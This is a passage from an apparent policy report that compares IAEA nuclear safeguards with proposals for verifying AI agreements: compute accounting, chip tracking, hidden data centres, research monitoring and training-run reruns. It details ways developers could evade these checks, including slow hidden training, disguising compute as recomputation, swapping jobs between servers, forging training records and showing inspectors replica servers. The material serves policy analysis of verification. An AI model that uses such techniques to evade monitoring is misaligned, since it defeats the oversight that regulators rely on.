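| None | 0 | 0.1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 0.2% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 2% |
| 240 kg | 30 | 50% |
| 372 kg | about 46 | 95% |

An operator that took 8 kg would barely change the odds. It could record the smaller stock truthfully and leave measurement error as the explanation, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". It could instead overstate the closing stock so that the books balance, which inspectors can discover only by measuring the containers. It could also adjust entries that nobody verifies, which the agency calls "MUF tuners", such as the amount thrown away as waste. Waste entries are a convenient place to hide a loss because the expected uncertainty for a separate waste store is 25%.

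Choosing an alarm level is therefore more than a statistical problem, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) treats material accountancy as part of an inspection game.

Closing the balance more often helps. With monthly balances at Rokkasho, each would cover about 667 kg, with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg and an alarm at 20 kg. Someone who took 240 kg in one month would have no chance of escaping detection. But a patient thief could take 8 kg over a year at less than 0.7 kg a month, far below the alarm level. If inspectors added up the twelve balances to look for a trend, the total would have a standard deviation of about 23 kg if the monthly errors were independent, and 80 kg again if the same systematic error affected every balance. This is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

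### A balance for compute

Compute is easier to account for than most of what goes into an AI model. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings with large power supplies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this specialisation and physical size as the reasons to count compute instead of the other ingredients.

A data centre would need two sets of books. The chips are items, like fuel assemblies, so the opening number plus deliveries minus removals should match the count exactly. This is the purpose of the hardware inventory that Krawec assessed. (A chip that never entered the books is a separate problem.) The work that the chips do is more like powder, because an inspector can only estimate it:

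unexplained compute = (chips × seconds × FLOP per second) − declared workloads

A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is one measure of how much of this computing matters. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and it places extra duties on the developer, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Training such a model is legal, but a developer might hide the run to avoid these duties.

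| Chips | Capacity in 30 days (FLOP) | 10% of capacity | 1% of capacity | Share equal to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.39% |

At the 100,000-chip site, an accounting error of 10% could hide two runs of threshold size, but an error of 1% could not hide one. At a site with a million chips of the same speed, or fewer but faster ones, even a 1% error could hide a run. As with plutonium, larger sites need a smaller percentage error to rule out a hidden run.

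Hidden use of compute would still be easier to detect than missing plutonium at Rokkasho. If the standard deviation at the 100,000-chip site really were 1%, the three-sigma alarm threshold would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP within the month would trigger the alarm about 80% of the time. At Rokkasho, the chance of an alarm for one significant quantity of plutonium was 0.2%.

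A developer could respond by training slowly. Spread over a year, the same run would take only 0.3% of the site's capacity. Even if the monthly errors were independent, the standard deviation for the year would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the alarm threshold would be 2.7 × 10^25, so the run would probably go undetected. The model would be delayed by many months, which may matter a great deal in a fast-moving industry. Missing such a run might be acceptable under a rule meant to slow development, but not under one meant to prevent a particular model from existing.

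### Estimating what the chips did

The figures so far assume that every chip runs at its theoretical top speed. Actual speeds range from below 1% to around 90% of that, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about half. Even a developer that declared all of its training would therefore leave about half of the theoretical capacity unexplained, and the inspector has to find out whether any of it was used for undeclared computing.

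*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to account for computing power. In one, an inspector could count the hours that chips were active, then calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken if the chips ran efficiently. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the developer declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP and the inspector assumes the chips ran at 50% of top speed, the run accounts for about 56 million of those chip-hours.

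Much depends on that assumption. If the developer's engineers achieved only 40%, the run took about 69 million chip-hours. The inspector would then treat almost 14 million hours of honest work as unexplained, enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the inspector instead assumes 40% and the developer has secretly reached 50%, the developer has the same 14 million hours to spare. The proposed remedy is to assume a high but achievable efficiency and help honest developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. Governments might dislike this because it could mean teaching a rival how to use its chips better.

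*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests estimating FLOP from the energy that reaches a data centre, but cautions that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The energy needed for one operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which would by itself use up a 1% margin of error.

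Chips also perform more operations than the model strictly requires, because training software often calculates an intermediate result twice rather than store it, which would be slower. An inspector who worked from power readings would have to limit how much of this recomputation a developer could claim. Without a limit, a developer could hide undeclared computation by reporting it as recomputation, much as a nuclear plant could hide missing plutonium by reporting it as waste.

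The same power reading may also be consistent with different amounts of work. For example, one server might be able to do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could declare 100 units of each job, but swap the jobs between the servers and do 200 of each, hiding half of the work. An inspector could prevent this by accepting only declarations that use each server roughly as efficiently as possible.

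The remaining method is to match patterns in power use or network traffic. A declared job should produce a recognisable rise and fall, and the inspector counts the chip-hours that fit. This avoids converting watts into FLOP, but a developer might be able to finish the declared job in fewer hours while imitating its pattern.

These methods could check one another. A developer that secretly became more efficient might escape the chip-hour calculation, but its new software could change the pattern of power use. Cloud companies' billing records are a more practical check for now, because they already show how many chip-hours each customer used. These records could be compared with the developer's own figures, much as the sender and receiver of a nuclear shipment each measure it and compare results. The check is weaker when the developer owns the data centre.

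None of this shows that 1% is achievable. The nuclear figures came from operating plants, whereas Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other computing as AI training. Existing rules do not provide for a balance. According to Ansari, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States (under an executive order it revoked in January 2025) all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

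### Training as a history

A balance can show that some compute is missing from a developer's declarations, but not what the developer did with it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed that chips save samples of a model's weights during training so that an inspector could later reconstruct what had happened. The weights change many times during training, and each chip holds some of these intermediate values in its memory.

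The system works as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. To protect secrets, both sides work with hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents.
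4. The two sides check, under secure conditions, that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that a developer cannot keep some of them out of the sample.

Under this scheme, a snapshot that matches no transcript is the equivalent of missing plutonium. It is better evidence than a gap in a total because measurement error cannot explain it, and the inspector does not need to know how efficiently the chips were running. Random snapshots might miss a secret job on one chip, but they would be much less likely to miss a run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks, which is why Shavit could rely on random sampling.

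Shavit presented the scheme as an outline with unsolved problems and acknowledged its limits. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The scheme did not cover small training runs, including further training of an existing large model. Once a forbidden model exists, anyone who has its weights can copy them without leaving a trace.

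*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published two years later, keeps the proposal's idea of repeating parts of a declared run, but also considers equipment outside the chip, such as devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Some of this equipment could be fitted to existing hardware, and the inspector would not have to rely on the chip's own reports. How well an inspector can confirm an individual workload is a separate question.

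*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that issue a receipt for each piece of work. If three devices contribute known amounts of compute to an intermediate result, the system can add their receipts together. It can eventually certify that a finished model took less than a given number of FLOP, without showing the inspector anything else about the model.

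Such a meter would remove most of the guesswork about efficiency. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they are accessible through the chip's firmware and were meant for debugging. A stronger design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each permitting only a licensed amount of work. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

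The obstacle to on-chip metering is the time needed to develop and deploy it. Ansari classes it as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have it. If chip companies had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have it between late 2031 and 2034.

### Compute leaves nothing to weigh

When nuclear inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, they can have the operator repeat the inventory. This is slow and expensive, but it can show whether the plutonium is there. Computing power is used up as the chips run, so an inspector who visits a data centre in June cannot measure what it did in March.

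Nuclear accounting has a partial precedent for this. A reactor's operator calculates how much plutonium has formed inside it from records of the heat it has produced, just as an inspector might calculate FLOP from chip-hours. But a reprocessing plant can later dissolve the fuel and measure the plutonium, which corrects any error in the calculation, and there is no equivalent measurement for compute.

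Shavit's snapshots are the best available substitute, since they record part of the flow for an inspector to examine afterwards. But they exist only if the chips were recording at the time. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to start keeping records before it had any reason for suspicion, and it could not recover any logs that were lost.

The opening stock is also a problem. A developer that starts from an existing model begins with all the compute that went into it, which a balance covering only the latest month would miss. Training data can also bring in uncounted compute, since a developer might use a large undeclared model to write text and then train a smaller, declared model on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open how to prevent developers from smuggling in computation as training data. In plutonium accounting this would be an unrecorded delivery,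 but inspectors can't detect text by its weight or radiation as they can plutonium.

### The amount that matters keeps changing

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP reflects the state of the AI industry at one moment, unlike the 8 kg figure for plutonium. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most powerful models had taken roughly that much compute to train. Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones as well.

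Better algorithms, however, would make accounting harder. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, one that took 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. That is less than half of the 1% error at the 100,000-chip site, so accounts that are accurate enough today would not be accurate enough then.

Rule-makers can revise the threshold, but it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would make an inspector's work much easier, since at the 100,000-chip site an inspector would detect a hidden run of that size about 80% of the time, even using accounts with a 10% error. Baker's concern about better algorithms is a reason to lower the threshold instead.

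The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to give the most advanced models extra scrutiny should rise with the industry, and accounting can probably keep up. But to control a specific dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to develop, until it is smaller than the measurement error. Compute accounting can therefore delay the spread of such a capability, but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

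*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. It adds that agreements may eventually have to cover work beyond the initial stage of training, which uses the most computing power, such as later stages or the running of finished models. A balance could include these, but the inspector would have many more workloads to check.

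### The same chips do harmless and dangerous work

Plutonium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the IAEA counts all of it. Dual use therefore does not by itself rule out accounting. A data centre's accounts can likewise cover every workload, and the developer then has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

The weak point in accounting for computing power is labelling what it was used for. As Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspectors have somewhat better tools for telling training apart from other work. Ansari reports that automated classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and network use. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against developers who try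 to disguise their training as something else. And if a classifier mislabelled even 5% of the work that the 100,000 chips could do in a month, the error would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold.

Non-AI work, such as climate simulation, also makes computing power harder to account for. An operator could move this work to other kinds of chip or, if the code is not sensitive, show it to the inspector. Otherwise, someone would have to devise a separate way to verify the work.

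Inspectors would also have less to classify if the connections between groups of chips were limited, an approach Scher and Thiergart favour. For instance, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. The inspector could then leave them out of the training balance as long as the outside link stayed slow. Much like sealing a container, this would let the inspector rely on a physical check instead of a doubtful judgement about software.

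A cruder solution is to limit how many chips anyone may own. Inspectors would then have to count all chips, declared and undeclared, but not check what they were used for. The limit would also burden everyone with a harmless use for chips.

### What the total leaves out

Even if all computing power were perfectly accounted for, an inspector would not know what a model can do. Of two training runs of 10^25 FLOP, one may produce a translation system and the other a model expert at hacking. Supporters of compute accounting mostly accept this and use the total to decide when a model needs further scrutiny. Under the EU's law, crossing the threshold leads to a risk assessment, so the FLOP count only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The count also lets an inspector find out that a model exists before anyone has explained or even tested it, which is useful when the model is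 opaque.

A trigger works only as well as it tracks the danger. Physicists can calculate what 8 kg of missing plutonium could do, but nobody can calculate from a FLOP count whether a model could break into a power grid. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's practical capabilities from its scale, and called for better ways to choose thresholds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise separates the question of whether a developer stayed below a certain number of operations from the question of whether staying below it makes anyone safer. Accountancy can address only the first question.

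## How can inspectors find what was never declared?

A material balance can be accurate and still cover only what the operator declared. In Iraq in 1991, the IAEA discovered how much such a balance can leave out, and it rebuilt much of its safeguards system in response.

### The unlisted buildings at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, then started a secret weapons programme that went undetected for a decade. Most of the work took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a site the agency knew well. Baute (2004), who was directing the agency's Iraq office when he wrote, explains that inspectors at the time were there to verify what a state had declared. Governments assumed that signatories would keep to the treaty, so nobody had given the agency the means to detect deception. Thome (1992),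 who served on the team the agency sent to investigate, recalled that the team began with little more information than twice-yearly inspections had gathered.

The accounts of Iraq's declared material could have been correct to the gram without exposing any of this.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to see any document, visit any place and question anyone. Iraq tried to hide as much as it could, but surprise visits, dust samples, purchasing records and intelligence from other governments revealed the broad extent of its nuclear weapons programme well before it revised its declaration in 1995. Iraq denied until that summer that a complex called Al Atheer was its centre for weapons work, but the agency had already had the complex destroyed.

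Early safeguards also missed secret sites elsewhere, but according to Baker, none of the programmes they missed produced a weapon before it was discovered or abandoned. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection methods tend to improve in jumps after crises. The Iraq crisis led to wider inspection rights, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led analysts to combine trade and shipping data. If AI verification follows the same pattern, inspectors will get the tools to find hidden activity after someone has hidden something important.

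### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to let inspectors check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. It produced the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement a state can accept on top of its existing safeguards.

According to the IAEA, a state with a protocol has to declare its nuclear material and also such things as its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, its uranium mines, and descriptions of the buildings on its nuclear sites. Those descriptions would have covered the buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places outside their routine inspections. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They are not allowed to check the whole declaration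 item by item. They choose places to visit in order to make sure that a nuclear site holds no undeclared material or to resolve an inconsistency.

Inspectors began to use environmental sampling regularly after it worked in Iraq. An inspector wipes a surface with ultraclean cotton, and a laboratory measures single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show what people handled there, even if they have since removed the equipment. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. Inspectors work in pairs and can first take a sample from their own hands and clothing, so that dust they brought with them does not cause a false alarm.

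The agency combines open sources with satellite images and information from other governments, such as export requests they have refused. Baker points out that voluntary tips from intelligence agencies help inspectors identify suspect sites.

Iraq also demonstrated the limits of remote information. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. The agency bought satellite images and later reviewed Iraq's import contracts, but Baute says that neither came close to showing whether nuclear work was going on. Within three months of their return, inspectors had resolved most of other governments' concerns. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme, and the American-led search after the invasion did not contradict this finding.

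### What "no indication" is worth

These reforms made possible the broader conclusion, which the IAEA first drew for a state in 1999. For 2024, it drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. According to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, inspectors saw no indication in either group that anyone had diverted declared material. In the 75 states they also saw no indication of undeclared material or activities, while in the 61 they were still evaluating that question. The evaluation can take years. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation in a 2026 statement.

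The value of the broader conclusion depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a hidden programme. It is not a claim that they have searched a country and found nothing hidden. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a state has a hidden programme. If the evaluation would reveal it 90% of the time, finding no indication lowers the chance to about 1%. If the evaluation would reveal it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the inspectors could not have noticed it at all, the chance stays at 10%.

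An AI inspectorate could use the same words about a developer, but their value would depend on what the developer might be hiding, because chips, data centres and research leave very different amounts of evidence.

### Undeclared chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not currently feasible because it would be too large and complex.

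Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

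A chip whose owner is missing from public records may be in legal use, so that million is not an estimate of smuggling. Knowing the owner doesn't settle the matter either, because the chip may no longer be at its recorded location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the alleged scheme, in which inspectors would be shown non-working replicas of the servers, with the right labels and serial numbers, while the real machines were already in China. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

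*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates methods that could be in place within about a year for checking where exported chips are and who has them. The table shows six of these methods.

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Stricter checks on customers | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
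| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Recalling random chips | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Novel | Not invasive |

Documents rate low partly because people can forge them and partly because chips soon become hard to trace. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, which pass them on to many resellers. Under American rules, Nvidia must investigate warning signs, but it is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it knew the reseller planned to divert the chips.

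Measuring signal delay is a newer way to locate a chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 100 km away. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or only that the network is slow. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track a shipment. Because operators can manipulate the delays to some extent, the paper recommends a dense network of servers and a register of where each chip should be.

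The software would cost under $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost only $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

The Super Micro case is a reason for caution about the high rating for on-site inspection. An inspector who only reads serial numbers may have a low identification probability even when standing in front of the right rack. The paper recommends testing whether the equipment works and checking labels for tampering. For stronger proof, an inspector could have a powered-on chip identify itself with its secret key, much as a nuclear inspector measures the radiation from a fuel assembly instead of trusting its label.

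Any single method can probably be evaded, so the paper recommends combining several. Signal delay could serve as a constant first check, backed up by video inspections, with site visits kept for high-risk exports or suspicious results.

### Undeclared data centres

Anyone who has collected chips outside the register needs a site to run them, and whether inspectors can find it depends largely on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column of the table assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second but runs at half that speed.

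| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 6 years |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

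This is fairly encouraging for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A site large enough to finish the run in three weeks is probably visible, and a site one-tenth the size would need eight months, which gives inspectors time to find it by other means. But one of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the smaller site could reach that limit in 23 days. They therefore expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of compute that matters falls.

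Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too, but few enough sites use more than 10 MW that inspectors can check them. One estimate puts the number of data centres of that size worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. Inspectors can't pick out a site using 0.1 MW from millions of ordinary business customers. They also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, just as they need permission to fly over a country, and only satellites work without the consent of the state under suspicion.

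Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out with full confidence a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Good chip tracking would help, because a state that could not secretly obtain new chips could hide only those it already had when the agreement began. Inspectors would then be looking for a fixed stock of chips that would gradually become obsolete.

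AI inspectors who reach a suspicious building can learn less about its past use than nuclear inspectors could in Iraq. Samples wiped from a surface can reveal uranium that was removed years ago. An empty hall with heavy cabling and cooling suggests that someone ran computers there, but it holds no trace of what they computed.

### Undeclared models and research

A developer might instead declare its buildings and chips and hide a project inside them. This case is the most like Tuwaitha in location, since the secret work there also took place on a known site, but the evidence it leaves is the least like that of nuclear work.

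*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence but does not settle which research to ban. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in what Scher calls an informal order of priority, and some of them are not yet ready to use.

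The first difficulty is that an undeclared project can be tiny compared with a site's total computing. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight chips at half speed could do that much in three days. If a site ran 100,000 chips at the same speed, a 1% error in its monthly compute balance could hide about 1,300 such projects.

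Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem. As Allison and Herzog note, a state can do the final assembly of a weapon in a small laboratory, where it is very hard to detect. Inspectors therefore monitor plutonium and enriched uranium, because every weapon needs at least one of them and both are hard to produce unnoticed. AI research has no essential ingredient that is as hard to hide.

Inspectors come closest to finding undeclared research when it is tested at large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the best models eventually need many more chips. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training on large monitored clusters and look for important undeclared methods. This could stop a secret project from using the largest data centres, but it would reveal the research only when someone tried to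 apply it.

Violations are also harder to recognise in AI development than in nuclear work. A particle of highly enriched uranium is physical evidence whatever its owner intended, but code for a new training method might be forbidden research or permitted maintenance, depending on how it changes a model's capabilities. If the model is opaque, the developers who wrote the code may not know its effect until they have trained and tested the model.

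For developers that have declared themselves, Scher gives the highest priority to automated code review. An AI system would screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings relevant to the agreement, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. How inspectors would confirm that the developer submitted everything, and that the reviewing system was competent and hard to fool, remains unsolved. Since that system would itself be an opaque model, inspectors would also need to check any report that it found no violations.

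Scher's next option is resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who works at an AI company every day can ask about an unfamiliar project and notice when the answers are inconsistent. Some AI companies already admit outside evaluators on their own terms. A company would more readily agree to keep records for inspectors to request, but the records would be weaker evidence.

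Scher also proposes that researchers register their plans in advance. This seems to deserve a higher place on the list, because inspectors would have to understand less. If a company must register every project of a certain kind, an unregistered one is a violation whether or not anyone can predict what it would lead to. The Additional Protocol similarly requires states to declare their fuel-cycle research.

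Inspectors would also struggle to find a finished model that the company keeps to itself. Scher suggests testing models for gains in capability that the declared work cannot explain, but inspectors can test only the models they are given. An unexpected gain would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of undeclared work, because nobody can reliably predict capabilities from the inputs to training.

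### People who know

In all these cases, people may be a better source than instruments. Scher rates whistleblowers and traditional intelligence as probably the most effective ways to detect secret projects. Whistleblowing is also among the easiest mechanisms to set up. Scher models it on a programme at the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For informants in hostile states, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money.

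The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of coming forward in a year, the chance of exposure that year is about 10% for a project known to ten people and about 63% for one known to 100. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, which is few enough for inspectors to offer them training and secure ways to report. But leaks become less likely as AI systems take over more of the research, because a project run mostly by software might have very few people who could report it.

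Iraq shows both the value and the risk of human sources. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised all of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, left the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it made new declarations and handed over large quantities of documents. But Baute warns that informants can embellish or invent stories that nobody can check. He believes that inspectors in Iraq could easily have settled many of the claims that circulated while they were away.

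A whistleblower at an AI company could reveal that an undeclared model exists, where it runs and what its developers have seen it do, but could not reveal capabilities that nobody has found.

Inspectors also need the right to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. According to Scher, no government has ever demanded one.

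## Can inspectors confirm which model was trained and which is running?

Finding and testing a model achieves little if the developer can swap it for another afterwards. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with the containers they measure, because they cannot remeasure every container on each visit. They attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the container, and they may also leave a camera in the store. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can rely on the old measurement; otherwise they have to measure again. The IAEA calls this unbroken evidence "continuity of knowledge".

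A seal is meant to reveal tampering, not prevent it, so it does not need to be strong. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should also be designed to reveal tampering rather than to be tamper-proof.

For a model, continuity of knowledge would mean evidence that the weights now running are the ones somebody tested and that they came from the training the developer declared.

### A hash in place of a seal

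The obvious substitute for a seal is a hash of the weights file. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, so inspectors can compare two hashes to tell, with probability very close to 1, whether the files are identical.

A drum of plutonium can be in only one place, but a developer can keep the tested file on a disk, with its hash intact, and run a different model on its servers. The inspector needs evidence that the servers are running the file with that hash.

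A hash can also be too sensitive. Before releasing a model, developers often compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This may barely affect the model's behaviour, but it changes the hash. Inspectors would have to test the compressed version that customers use, or repeat the compression themselves.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

To connect a hash to a computation, the developer commits to a record of its work and the inspector has randomly chosen parts of it repeated. For training, the procedure is as follows:

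1. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the weights, along with the data, code and settings it used between them. It gives the inspector hashes of all these files, so it cannot alter them later without detection.
2. Once the inspector has the hashes, they pick segments of the run at random.
3. The developer sends the files for those segments to equipment that the inspector trusts, which checks them against the hashes.
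4. The equipment loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeats the training steps.
5. It compares the result with the developer's checkpoint at the end of the segment and accepts any difference within a set tolerance.

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors can verify practically every property of a training run by rerunning parts of it, because the developer has to supply the complete record to a data centre that both sides trust. The final checkpoint should have the same hash as the model the developer deploys. Inspectors can also check a finished model by rerunning a sample of its answers to users.

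Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this kind of check on 2,700 training runs of very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They first screened each run's statistics, such as the size of the changes to the weights, for anything unusual. This exposed some crude tampering, but a forger who copied statistics from a genuine run looked no more suspicious than an honest developer. Rerunning segments of the training did catch such forgeries. By their formula, if a developer has fabricated a fifth of the segments, ten random checks will find at least one fabricated segment about 89% of the time.

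The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the checker also trained a reference model for the statistical screening. No inspectorate could do that much computation for a leading AI model, so inspectors would have to rely on the reruns.

A successful rerun shows that the record is consistent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds the condition that nobody could feasibly have produced a consistent record without doing the declared work. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers forged records that passed an earlier scheme, for less than the cost of honest training. One defence is to require a verifiably random order for the training data, which gives a forger less freedom to arrange the data to fit a false record.

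Inspectors can also test a checkpoint on the text that the developer reports having just used, because a language model briefly does better on text it was recently trained on. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can pass this test even if the developer also secretly trained it on other text.

In one proposed system, the developer does most of the checking. At every training step, software on the developer's machines records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights, designed so that altering even a few weights changes the summary. The software also replays a random 1% of the steps. The inspector receives a signed log, which takes little computation to check. The replays would probably miss a single falsified step, but if the developer falsified 300, they would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

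On a model with 2 billion weights, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. That model size is much closer to a practical scale than the SciCheck experiments, though still far below the largest models. The main weakness is that the fast version relies on a disguised checking program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or modify the program. A version based on cryptographic proofs would avoid that assumption but be slower.

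### Why honest computations disagree

A rerun may differ slightly from the original even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

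AI chips split long sums into parts and work on them at the same time. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The numbers computed for one customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the model at that moment.

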